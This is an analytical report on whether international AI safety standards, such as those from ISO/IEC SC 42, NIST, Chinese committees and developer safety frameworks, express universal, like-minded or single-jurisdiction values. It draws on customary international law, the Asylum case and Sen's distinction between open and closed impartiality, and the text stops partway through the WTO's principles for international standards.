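# Whether international AI safety standards reflect shared human interests or one jurisdiction's values

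## What AI safety standards are and who writes them

AI safety standards are written rules for building, testing and running artificial intelligence so that it does less harm. Standards committees, government agencies and developers write them, and rules from very different places are often similar. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) reports that California, Illinois and New York require the top developers to disclose how they test for "catastrophic risks". A Chinese national standard lists the main security risks in a generative model's training data and output. In *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, Zhu (2024) describes the list as criteria for moderating content.

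Governments disagree about whose values international AI standards reflect. In its July 2025 *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration committed to promoting the adoption of American AI standards worldwide. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* quotes the plan's complaint about international codes of conduct that "promote cultural agendas that do not align with American values". China says AI governance should serve "the good of all humanity", and in September 2026 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun objected to exclusive blocs, according to Khaama Press' *China warns against AI "fearmongering," says rivalry threatens global AI governance*. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) describe China's own diplomacy on AI governance as an offensive in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. However, a comparison in Just Security found that the two governments'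 2025 plans converged on several points, including setting standards and managing AI risks.

Standards are worth contesting because, as Zhu notes, a country can use them to advance its values, preferred technology and strategic interests. A standard that defines "training data" gives a government much less room to do this than one that lists the answers a model must refuse to give. Whether a standard is universal, shared only among like-minded states or particular to one country therefore depends partly on what kind of standard it is and who had a say in it.

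A norm is a rule of conduct, written or unwritten, that a group expects its members to follow. A standard is a norm that a recognised body has written down and issued, usually for voluntary use. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, uses the formal definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The technical specification is the part of a standard that sets a definition, format, method of measurement or threshold, so that an outsider can check whether a product meets it. Much of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, which may have dangerous abilities.

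### Five types of standard

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) sorts standards by purpose, using a classification from Christopher Thomas and Florian Ostmann. Most of the examples below come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private bodies that publish AI standards jointly.

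Terminology standards define terms. ISO/IEC 22989, for example, defines general AI terms, including "AI bias". Process and management standards specify which procedures an organisation should have. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system of a company that makes or uses AI, including its policies, responsibilities and reviews. A company can meet such a standard without anyone having established how safe its product is.

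Measurement standards specify how to obtain a number. ISO lists one for assessing classification systems, which sort inputs such as images into categories. Product testing and performance standards specify which tests a product should undergo and, in some cases, what result is good enough. ISO's catalogue includes a draft of this kind on red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its failures. Fort groups measurement and testing together because they overlap so much in frontier safety. Separating them is better for examining shared values, because two governments can agree on how to count a model's dangerous answers but disagree about how many to tolerate.

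Interface standards make products work together, as a common gauge does for railways. One example is ITU-T Y.3176, which covers integrating AI into telecommunications networks. Roberts and Ziosi find little demand for interface standards in advanced AI, because different companies' models seldom need to connect. That removes one of the usual reasons for adopting the same standard worldwide.

### How the standards bodies decide

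The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Each country sends one national body, and all national bodies have an equal vote. According to ISO, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the United States and also runs the secretariat. The Standardization Administration of China represents China. The European Union has no seat, but the European Commission has liaison status.

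The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) describes how an international standard is adopted. A majority of member countries must first approve the project. Experts in a working group then write a draft, and Fort says that they should argue on technical grounds and leave national interests aside. Later drafts go to all member countries, which comment through national "mirror committees" that follow the international committee's work. China's mirror committee drew over 400 representatives of government, industry and universities to a meeting in December 2025, SESEC (2026) reports. Members decide much by consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition, not unanimity. Unanimity is still common. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the delegates passed every resolution unanimously unless the record notes otherwise. The procedure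 is slow, and committees typically revise a standard every five years. Most finished standards are behind a paywall.

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards that will support the EU's AI Act. Many of these derive from ISO/IEC texts. The European and international bodies cooperate under the Vienna Agreement and sometimes vote together. For example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) schedules a joint ballot with JTC 21 on a specification for the functional safety of AI systems.

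The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the Department of Commerce, and foreign delegations have no vote in it. Its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance, but a president's administration can order changes to it. In its 2025 action plan, the federal government told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

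According to Zhu, research institutes and private companies drafted China's national AI standards, while the state planned and supported the work, set its limits and published the results. Zhu therefore rejects the common view that Chinese ministries dictate standards to firms. The state's limits can still be strict, however. TC260, the cybersecurity committee of the Standardization Administration of China, took its security requirements for generative AI directly from a regulation that seven state departments had issued.

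Two other bodies have less influence on frontier safety. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is part of the United Nations. Critics cited by Fort say its loose procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and some major US companies have dropped out. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, has published a standard on algorithmic bias. Fort does not consider the IEEE truly international, because its participants are disproportionately American.

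### Company frameworks and joint pledges

A safety framework is a document in which a developer says which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, what results would count as a warning, and what safeguards would follow. The company writes, approves and can rewrite the framework itself, without national delegations or a ballot. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, sixteen developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia jointly promised to publish such frameworks, but each could still choose its own thresholds. According to Zhu, 28 countries backed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, a government pledge on the risks of frontier AI.

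A good deal of material falls between the framework and the formal standard and does a similar job to a standard. Roberts and Ziosi point to guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, benchmarks from the engineering consortium MLCommons, and the output of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. The 50 experts on AI standards they interviewed named this overlap as one reason few companies adopt the international standards. ISO/IEC 42001, which Anthropic and others have adopted, is an exception. If the interviewees are right, the similarities between developers' practices in different countries probably come more from frameworks, pledges and law than from the standards SC 42 has voted on.

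### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Companies adopt interface standards without much prompting, because compatible products reach a wider market. Safety standards mostly protect other people, so somebody usually has to give companies a reason to follow them.

Law is the most direct way to make a standard binding, since a legislature can require compliance with it by naming it in a statute. The EU has chosen a softer method, called the presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the relevant CEN and CENELEC standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the AI Act unless someone shows otherwise. A developer may comply in some other way, but it then has to show that its approach meets the requirement. The standard is optional, but it will be hard to ignore for a firm that wants to sell in Europe. In China, the binding rule can also come before the standard, as it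 did with the TC260 requirements, which filled in the detail of an existing rule.

A government can enforce a standard without a new statute by declining to buy from suppliers who do not comply. The American action plan recommends that federal agencies contract only with developers of large language models whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". No standards committee wrote that condition, but a purchasing rule could just as easily refer to an ISO standard.

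Private contracts can have the same effect. In some industries a few dominant buyers demand certification, and their suppliers comply. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because customers come from every sector and none has comparable power over the developers. Trade law also encourages the use of international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, countries should base their technical regulations on these standards where they exist. But a government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate policy aim, and in practice governments do diverge.

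### Fort's three groups

Fort's paper, published when governments had just begun to set up AI safety institutes, is an early attempt to say which countries should write which standards. It considers three groupings in which the institutes might work. The first is the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration of May 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The second is the United States and China, with or without the other signatories. The third is the membership of SC 42.

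Fort rates each group on three criteria. Responsiveness is the ability to keep pace with AI and revise standards in time. Legitimacy depends on broad participation and on endorsement by the relevant countries. Expertise is the technical knowledge needed to write rules that people can apply and check.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
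| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| SC 42 members | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

Thresholds go to the Seoul group because they depend on how much risk countries will accept, and like-minded countries are more likely to agree on that. Incident plans suit the United States and China because they could build trust without a wider agreement on values. Terminology and interfaces go to the largest group because broad participation is most useful there.

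SC 42 has grown since Fort wrote. In December 2020 it had 31 participating members, 16 observing members and six published standards, according to an archived ISO page. Fort found 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024, with 31 standards published. By September 2025, according to SC 42's own business plan, it had 49 participating and 26 observing members, 40 published standards and 61 projects under way, and more than a third of the national bodies came from developing countries. On Fort's criteria, the committee has gained legitimacy. Growth has not visibly slowed its output. It published about nine standards in the thirteen months after Fort's count, compared with roughly seven a year before, though these totals do not show how long each standard took.

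Fort argues for the ratings in prose and does not base them on measurements. One rating is inconsistent, since Fort gives the Seoul group low legitimacy in the summary but says in the discussion only that the group's exclusivity might slightly reduce its legitimacy. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is also an awkward example for SC 42. It has little to do with interfaces in the railway sense, and Fort reports that NIST places it among the subjects that still need basic research.

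The idea that a wider group should take on standards with less room for disagreement over values has support from Shotaro Nagino, whose aims are quite different. In a chapter of Gorman, Kamath and colleagues (2026), *Technology Standards as Foreign Policy*, Nagino wants Japan, the United States and Europe to compete with China through standards. Nagino sees little risk in an agreed vocabulary, but urges like-minded countries to write their values into the methods for evaluating technology. Roberts and Ziosi divide the work by how well established the issues are. They would give well-established issues to the traditional bodies and have newer, quicker institutions write the detailed specifications for frontier AI.

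The case for Fort's first group has weakened the most. It rested on the assumption that safety institutes shared a mission and governments shared values. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, as Just Security notes, and the American one has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Atlantic Council sees a jibe at the G7's code of conduct in the American action plan, and all seven G7 members belong to the Seoul group.

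## What makes a norm universal, like-minded or particular

Whether a norm is universal, like-minded or particular depends on why its parties accept it, as well as how many there are. Eleven friendly governments, for example, can agree on a rule that the rest of the world has good reason to refuse.

A universal norm is one that parties with different values and levels of power each have reason to accept, though their reasons may differ. Philosophers call this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. A like-minded norm is accepted because of commitments or interests that only a group of allied or similar actors shares. A particular norm depends on a single jurisdiction's institutions, ideology or strategic position for its justification or benefit.

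On these definitions, a norm that only one country follows can be universal if every other country has reason to follow it too, while one that 190 countries follow can be particular if it mainly serves one of them and the rest comply to keep access to that country's market. Like-minded actors don't have to be friends. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no other state may train frontier models. Their values differ, but this would be a like-minded norm because it would protect their lead in AI, an interest only the leaders have.

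### Three senses of "universal"

People who call a norm universal may mean that everyone accepts it, that everyone has reason to accept it, or that it is good for everyone. Any one of these can hold without the others.

Imagine that one state controls the supply of advanced chips and cuts off any country that refuses to open its data centres to inspection. Every country complies out of fear. They have all adopted the rule, meaning that they follow it, but they have not endorsed it. Endorsing it would mean accepting the reasons for it, and the threat gives them no reason to think the rule is justified. If the inspectors also steal trade secrets, the rule is bad for most of the countries that follow it.

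Now suppose that inspections would prevent a disaster affecting every country, but no country has agreed to them. The only plan on offer gives one government the sole right to inspect and exempts its own laboratories. Every country would be better off with this plan than with nothing, but other governments could reasonably refuse to live under a rival's permanent supervision and hold out for a joint inspectorate. The plan would therefore benefit every country, even though they have not all accepted it and it is not acceptable to all of them.

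A norm can also be acceptable to everyone without being accepted by everyone or good for everyone. Developers might all have good reason to accept a rule requiring them to withdraw any model that fails an agreed test, since none of them knows in advance whose model will fail. If nobody has adopted the rule, it is not universally accepted. It is also not good for everyone, because a company that withdraws its only product may go bankrupt.

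The definition of a universal norm uses the second sense, acceptability. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen defends a similar view in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999). He argues that if a universal value needed everyone's consent, there might be no such values, since somebody has objected even to motherhood. When Gandhi called non-violence universal, he meant that people everywhere had good reason to value it, not that they all practised it.

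Acceptability is harder to check than acceptance. As Sen says, a claim that something is acceptable depends partly on what people would think of an idea they have not yet properly considered, and a government can easily attribute to foreigners whatever reasons suit it. Sen's evidence comes from people who had tried democracy. Support for it grew as it spread, and people often protested its overthrow. In the 1970s an Indian government suspended many civil and political rights and then called an election, in which one of the world's poorest electorates firmly rejected the suspension. These voters had lived with the rights and lost them before they chose. AI safety norms are too new to have a comparable record.

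### How a practice becomes customary law

International lawyers face a similar problem when someone claims that an unwritten rule binds every state. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, set out how to settle such claims in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018).

A rule of customary law needs a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*, and each needs its own evidence. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but this is only a courtesy because none of them thinks the law requires it. A belief that something ought to be law, with no practice behind it, is only an aspiration. Belief and practice can also conflict. When the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, considered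 nuclear weapons in 1996, it found some emerging belief in a ban, but strong adherence to deterrence prevented a customary rule.

State practice must be widespread, representative and consistent. The International Law Commission sets no minimum number of states and does not require all of them to take part. A representative practice includes states from different regions and with different interests, and above all the states that the rule affects most. A state does not belong to this last group just because it is powerful. For a rule on foreign investment, the group includes both countries that export capital and countries that receive it.

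Consistency means that states do nearly the same thing. In a dispute over fisheries, the court refused to treat a ten-mile limit as a general rule because some states used it and others used a different distance. However, a breach does not necessarily count against a rule, because a government that breaks the rule and claims an exception confirms that the rule exists.

A state's reasons for following a practice also matter. If states follow it purely for convenience, or because a treaty or their own domestic law obliges them to, they have not shown that they accept it as customary law. A state gives better evidence of acceptance when it follows a practice to its own disadvantage. Silence can count as acceptance only if the state knew of the practice, was able to respond and had reason to.

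A state can stay outside a general custom, but only if it objects while the rule is still forming, makes the objection clear to other states and maintains it. The rule binds all other states, unless so many object that it never forms.

Some customs apply only among a limited number of states, sometimes as few as two. Lawyers call these particular customary law, but they resemble like-minded norms more than particular ones because more than one state shares them. The test for them is stricter than the test for general custom in one respect, because every state in the group must have accepted the practice as law. They create no rights or duties for states outside the group.

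### The Asylum case

The best-known dispute over a custom of this kind followed a military rebellion in Peru in October 1948. The authorities wanted the party leader Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre for instigating it. According to the International Court of Justice's *Asylum Case* (1950), the Colombian ambassador in Lima granted him asylum in January 1949 and asked Peru to give him safe passage out of the country, but Peru refused.

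Colombia argued that a country granting asylum may decide by itself whether the person's offence is political, and that its decision binds the other country. It relied partly on treaties and partly on a custom among Latin American states. The International Court of Justice required Colombia to prove a constant and uniform usage, which states granting asylum exercised as a right and the other states respected as a duty.

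Colombia cited many cases in which one government had granted asylum and another had respected it, but it could not show that these governments had felt obliged to accept the rule. The court found that political expediency had heavily influenced their practice. The treaties gave Colombia little support. Of the two more recent ones containing the rule, one had no more than eleven ratifications and the other had two. The court added that even if some Latin American states had such a custom, it could not bind Peru, which had repudiated the rule by not ratifying either treaty.

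Peru had declined to ratify a treaty, which is hardly the clear and repeated protest the Commission now asks of a persistent objector. But while a state that wants to escape a general custom has to prove that it objected, whoever invokes a smaller group's custom has to prove that the other state accepted it.

The court also found no legal duty behind the practice of safe passage. Ambassadors who grant asylum often request it at once, and the local government is often willing to agree. The ambassador does not want to house the person indefinitely, and the government is frequently glad to see an opponent leave, so their coinciding interests are enough to explain the practice. Coinciding interests may also explain similar behaviour by AI developers.

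Each side also produced old official papers in which the other had contradicted its current position on who decides whether an offence is political. The court did not treat these papers as decisive, but they suggest that a government's view of the rule may have depended on whether it was the one giving asylum.

### Peremptory norms

A few rules, called peremptory norms or *jus cogens*, bind even states that object. States may not agree to set one aside, and a treaty that conflicts with one is void. The International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) lists eight examples, including the bans on genocide, slavery and torture.

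To be peremptory, a norm must already belong to general international law, and a very large and representative majority of states must accept that no state may depart from it. That acceptance must extend across regions, legal systems and cultures, so a large majority from one part of the world is not enough. The International Law Commission treats this as a qualitative judgement and gives no figure. An American appeals court did consider numbers when it ruled that the prohibition of the death penalty was not peremptory, since only 61 countries, about 32 per cent, had abolished the penalty completely.

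This is the nearest thing in international law to a definition of a universal norm, but it measures acceptance, so a rule that every government has reason to accept but few have noticed would fail. Haque (2022) criticises the Commission's commentaries for tending to put the ban on departures at the centre of this area of law, and argues that the moral function of peremptory norms explains them better. If so, the agreement of most governments is evidence that people in very different societies can see the reasons against slavery, but it is not what makes slavery wrong everywhere. The requirement of a representative majority is therefore worth borrowing for AI, because agreement between unlike parties is better evidence of acceptability than the same number of signatures from allies.

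Governments have been cautious about the Commission's text. A draft UN General Assembly resolution only took note of it and of the range of comments governments had made.

### Companies and a norm from 2024

The law of custom, applied strictly, does not cover AI companies. According to the International Law Commission, the conduct of corporations neither creates nor expresses customary law, and is relevant only as far as states endorse or react to it. States have reacted to frontier AI, but mostly without binding themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys international instruments on AI, only one of which is legally binding. The United Nations initiative of August 2025 covers all member states, but it created only a scientific panel and a global dialogue. The disclosure laws in California, Illinois and New York are government conduct, but the practice of a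 country's constituent states usually counts for less than that of its central government.

The tests are more useful as an analogy. For example, the norm that a frontier developer should publish a safety framework became a joint pledge at Seoul in May 2024. Its recency does not rule it out. The Commission requires no particular duration, although some time must pass because there is no such thing as "instant custom".

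Generality is a bigger problem. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twenty companies had signed the pledge by November 2025 and that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published the promised framework. Publication by the other twelve might count as a widespread practice among signatories, but not a representative one, because none of the twelve was Chinese. Consistency is also doubtful, since each company chooses its own thresholds, much as the states in the fisheries dispute chose their own distances.

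Developers are also not the only parties whose acceptance ought to count. In the Commission's investment example, they correspond to the countries that export capital, and countries that use frontier models without building any correspond to those that receive it. Company pledges do not record the views of countries that only use the models.

There is even less sign that companies regard the norm as an obligation, which would mean following it even when rivals drop it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that developers revise their commitments unilaterally and don't have to justify their safety decisions in any forum. When one developer lowers its standards, competition encourages the others to follow.

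The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. If a company gave up a valuable model and cited this promise, that would be better evidence of commitment than publishing another framework. Even a company that broke the promise but claimed an exception would be treating it as a rule, unlike one that quietly rewrote its framework.

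Negligence law may apply better to companies than the law of custom does. Courts ask whether a defendant's practice was reasonable, and an entire industry's common practice can fail that test. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary guidance such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework may therefore already carry legal weight. But national courts decide what is reasonable, and they might disagree with one another.

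### Is "like-minded" a reason or a label?

Calling states like-minded does not explain why they agree if their agreement is the only evidence that they are like-minded. Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* describes the Seoul signatories as American-allied democracies, and also gives a reason for their agreement, which is that they all place a high value on safety, human rights and civil liberties.

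If the shared commitments explain the agreement, a country outside the alliance with the same commitments should accept the norm, and an ally that abandons them should drop it. If the alliance explains it, acceptance should depend on diplomatic relations. The American change of course on AI safety in 2025 is some evidence against both explanations. The other signatories were still American allies, but that wasn't enough to hold the agreement together. The commitments also turned out to be partly those of the governments in office in May 2024, which elections can replace.

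Human rights are also an odd basis for a class of like-minded norms. The Commission's list of peremptory norms includes the bans on torture, slavery and racial discrimination, which it does not treat as specific to any alliance. An AI safety rule that rests on these bans has a fair claim to be universal. The like-minded class would then cover narrower questions, such as how much risk to accept for a given benefit, or how far privacy should limit what a safety tester may see.

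International law leaves room for such a class. The International Law Commission allowed that a particular custom could develop among states linked by a common cause or interest instead of by geography. One speaker told the Commission in 2018 that the category had no clear use without examples, and that particular custom might blur the line between custom and treaty. The final commentary does not really resolve this, since the disputes it lists concern enclaves, shared waters, border rivers and other matters between neighbours. Even if the category is sound, each state in the group must accept the rule for itself to be bound by it.

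Calling a group "like-minded" therefore explains its agreement on a norm only if someone can name a commitment that members share and outsiders lack, and show that the norm depends on it. Otherwise, the term describes only who was allied at a particular time, as seems to have been the case with Fort's group of 2024.

A like-minded norm could spread far beyond the original alliance. Fort suggests that the group could later submit its standards to SC 42 for adoption as international standards, and that other countries might copy them in the meantime. The norm would become universal only if the countries that adopted it later had their own reasons to accept it.

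### Five tests

The definitions depend on parties' reasons, which outsiders cannot observe directly. Five tests provide indirect evidence of those reasons. The names of the tests are this report's own, but the arguments they refer to come from law, philosophy and political science.

- Pressure test: does the norm survive when the market, legal or political pressure to follow it disappears?
- Reversal test: would each party still accept the norm if the parties exchanged positions?
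- Application test: do parties who agree on a norm's wording decide the same concrete cases the same way?
- Replacement test: can a party substitute its own version of a component without loss of safety or compatibility?
- Separation test: can the parties remove a disputed clause while the rest of the standard keeps its purpose and still works?

In the Asylum judgment, the court applied something close to the pressure test when it gave little credit to practice that expediency could explain. The old papers from Colombia and Peru suggest that both governments might have failed the reversal test. The separation test has a counterpart in treaty law. When a new peremptory norm conflicts with part of an existing treaty, the International Law Commission would keep the rest only if the conflicting provisions are separable in practice, were not an essential basis of the parties' consent, and continuing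 without them would not be unjust.

The replacement and separation tests need a text with distinct parts, so they work best on technical specifications, where an engineer can swap one measurement method for another and see whether the results still agree. A government's view of free speech can't be tested this way, so evidence about it has to come mainly from the pressure, reversal and application tests.

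## Whether a norm's country of origin shows whose values it holds

People who distrust an AI safety norm often start with who wrote it. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People from one country or bloc wrote most of the norm.
2. Authors write their own values into the rules they make.
3. So the norm expresses that country's or bloc's values.

Critics use this argument against both China and the West. Ferreira Gomes, Okano-Heijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics?*, warn that China's state-led strategy aims to embed Chinese standards in the world economy. They want Europe to find like-minded partners and "amplify its values", but accept that Western powers largely dominated the international standards bodies from the ITU's founding in 1865. Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, argues that the dominant idea of AI safety is Western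 and mainly serves institutions in rich countries.

If the argument were sound, no norm could be universal, because every norm has authors from some country. So at least one step in the argument must be weaker than it looks.

### Who writes the standards

One country did most of the writing for some documents, such as company safety frameworks and NIST's risk framework. In December 2025 China published three national standards on large AI models. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), Siemens was the only foreign company that helped develop the first two.

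SC 42 is a harder case. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reported that it had more than 800 experts from 75 national bodies by September 2025. The national bodies have equal votes, but they vote late in the process, and the people who run the working groups and edit the drafts have more say over the wording. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), lists the national body for each of 17 leadership and secretarial posts, and for 11 editing jobs that SC 42 renewed in October 2020.

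| National body | Posts, November 2024 | Editing jobs renewed, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 0 |
| Japan | 3 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 4 |
| Ireland | 2 | 0 |
| France | 1 | 2 |
| China | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 0 | 2 |
| India | 0 | 1 |
| Australia, Canada, Italy, South Africa, Switzerland | 1 each | 0 |

Wael Diab, an American, has chaired SC 42 since it began, and ISO lists his current term as running to the end of 2027. Yet none of the 11 editing jobs went to an American. Rich countries held 15 of the 17 posts, well above their share of the membership.

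China's share has grown since then. SESEC reports that by December 2025, Chinese experts led two of the five main working groups, including the one on data, which an American had led a year earlier. China had over 100 registered experts, roughly an eighth of the total. They had led the work on six of the 40 standards that SC 42 had published by September, and were leading five more. That is a large share for one of 75 countries, but far from enough to control the committee.

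The claim that a norm's origin shows whose values it holds is more plausible for a bloc than for a country. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 participating members for its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo, of which ten belong to the European Union and two are African. Europe also has its own committee, JTC 21, with more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

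### Whether authors write in their own values

A Chinese-led project at SC 42 provides a check on the second premise. The project, ISO/IEC TS 25568, will give guidance on the risks of generative AI. Experts from Alibaba Cloud contribute to it and were also the main drafters of a proposed Chinese national standard on the subject. If drafters simply wrote their country's values into a text, the international draft should suit China well. But according to SESEC, an Alibaba Cloud expert told the Chinese committee that only the framework would carry over and that the technical specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China. The drafters expected to change too much for the Chinese standard to count even as a modified adoption of the international one.

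The drafters may have left out whatever they expected other delegations to reject, or those delegations may have removed it. Either way, the committee limited how much of the drafters' own outlook reached the text. The mismatch may also have come more from Chinese law or the Chinese market than from values. SESEC does not list the specifications that would change, so the case is evidence against the premise but does not refute it.

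Standards also travel in the other direction. A Chinese standard on AI risk management, published in October 2025, took its description of the risk management process from ISO/IEC 23894, which had an editor from the German national body in 2020. The Chinese committee devised its own way of grading risks. In both cases, the borrowing side adopted the account of how to manage risk more readily than the detailed requirements.

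Chinese experts also led work on ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. Western safety researchers worry about losing control of AI too, so the specification's subject is weak evidence of its authors' nationality.

Countries may write standards because they have the expertise or expect to profit. Ferreira Gomes and colleagues say that a country's position in standardisation depends largely on its technological capabilities. Huawei's contributions to mobile network standards increased its influence and its capacity to pay for further research, but a radio standard can have these effects without containing a Chinese view of how to order society. Many of the Chinese experts whom SESEC observed wanted to publish their generative AI standard before the international one, partly to gain a first-mover advantage. A standard that favours its drafters'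 industry may be unfair, but that doesn't show that it imposes their values.

Even if both premises were true, they would not show that a norm reflects only one country's values, because other countries may hold the same values. Philosophers call judging a claim by its source the genetic fallacy. Suppose a committee of Californians wrote a rule requiring operators to be able to disconnect any AI system that runs a power grid. The rule would express Californian values, but people in Lagos would have just as much reason to want it.

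A country also has no single set of values for its engineers to write down. Okolo points out that AI systems disproportionately harm Black, Latino, Indigenous, disabled and poor people in rich Western countries too. An American standard may therefore serve some Americans badly.

### The risks that authors leave out

Origin matters more when authors decide which risks a standard will cover, before they draft its clauses. People tend to list the dangers they know, so every clause may be acceptable everywhere while the list as a whole suits some countries better than others. A reader who checks the clauses one by one will miss this bias because it comes from the risks left out.

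Amartya Sen's distinction between closed and open impartiality explains how fair-minded people can produce such a list. Members of a group practise closed impartiality when they treat one another even-handedly but consult nobody else. Sen's main example is John Rawls's thought experiment, in which the members of a society choose its principles without knowing what place they will have in it. Open impartiality also requires them to consider how their rules look from outside, as Adam Smith recommended with his idea of an impartial spectator.

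Sen objects that closed impartiality removes bias between members but leaves any prejudice they all share. Smith's example was infanticide in ancient Greece, which even Plato and Aristotle accepted. A closed group can also neglect outsiders affected by its decisions.

A fair vote among the Seoul signatories would be impartial only in the closed sense. SC 42 has a much wider membership, but equal votes will not help if all the active delegations overlook the same risk. Open impartiality requires consulting outsiders and answering their objections, but not giving every one of them a vote. SC 42 does some of this through liaison organisations, which may see its documents or join its working groups. ISO lists 29, including UNESCO and Consumers International. At least eight are European, and none is a regional organisation from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

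In an essay for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Okolo argues that this kind of narrowness affects AI safety as a whole. The essay is about the "Global Majority", meaning Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East, Oceania, and Central, South and Southeast Asia. Okolo reports that African researchers contribute less than 0.05 per cent of publications at AI conferences. Widely used tests of language models, such as TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE, rely on knowledge of American law, politics and culture, and most tests are in English. A model could do well on them and still behave badly in Quechua or Haitian Creole.

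Okolo's essay introduces a series by six researchers, whose concerns differ by region:

- Grace Chege examines Africa's dependence on the producers of openly available models, and what it means for safety research there.
- Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon want safety evaluations in Southeast Asia's own languages, and new ways for the public to take part.
- Maia Levy-Daniel calls for Latin America to develop technical safety measures and rules that fit local conditions.
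- Ben Kereopa-Yorke argues that the discussion in Oceania puts growth and control ahead of sustainability and sovereignty, and proposes frameworks based on environmental justice.
- Craig Ramlal wants Caribbean countries to have more control over the collection and use of their data.

Okolo also argues that AI safety discussions have paid too much attention to speculative threats to human survival and too little to present harms. This is a weaker reason to call the agenda Western. A catastrophe that began in a Californian data centre could also kill people in Nairobi, so they have reason to want the agenda to cover it, even if they would not put it first.

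Much of Okolo's evidence concerns who is missing from the discussion. Their absence makes omissions likely, but it does not show that they would have written a very different list. A committee's refusal to cover a risk that these researchers had proposed would be stronger evidence.

### Whether authors can add what they left out

Some omissions are easy to fix. If a standard tests a model's answers only in English, the committee can add questions in Hausa without changing the English ones. Several of Okolo's proposals are additions like this. American companies cite their models' results on the US bar exam, and Okolo suggests adding the West African school-leaving exam, Brazil's national secondary school exam and Thailand's medical licensing exam. These exams measure ability more than safety, but a committee could add local safety tests in the same way.

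SC 42 has already widened its list. At its first meeting, in Beijing in 2018, it resolved to include societal concerns in its work. It has since published documents on unwanted bias and environmental sustainability, and its 2025 plan includes new work on reporting AI incidents. Gaps that a committee can fill this way justify extending a standard, but they are a poor reason to reject what it already contains.

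Other omissions are harder to repair because the missing item competes with something already in the standard. Testers have limited time and money, so a new test may displace an old one. If a small island state wanted a cap on the energy used to train models, the cap could prevent companies from building the systems that a frontier safety standard is written to cover. A community's control over its data could also conflict with a safety tester's wish to inspect it. The argument from omission is strong in such cases because drafters would have to reconsider the standard's priorities.

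Not every missing risk belongs on the list, either. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) observes that China defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. A Western author might leave out "social stability" for fear that governments would use it to silence critics. Anyone who wants to add it to an international standard has to give other countries a reason to accept it, as the original authors had to do for the risks they included.

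A more varied group of authors should overlook less. Chatham House praises an international scientific report on advanced AI, published in interim form in May 2024, with contributions by scientists from 30 countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. The report set out the evidence without imposing a single definition of AI safety. Chatham House adds that some scientists bring political bias to their work, so including many nationalities does not guarantee impartiality.

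### Trade law's procedural test

Trade law avoids most of these arguments by examining the body that issued a standard. The World Trade Organization (WTO) needs such a test to decide which standards its members should use. Its agreement on technical barriers to trade defines an international body as one "whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all Members". According to the WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, a standard is international mainly because of the character of the body that issued it. The standard's subject matter does not appear to count.

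In November 2000, the committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for writing international standards. The WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017) gives them in full:

- Transparency: the body publishes its plans, proposals and results, and allows enough time for written comments.
- Openness: relevant bodies from every WTO member can join without discrimination and take part at every stage.
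- Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile conflicting views.
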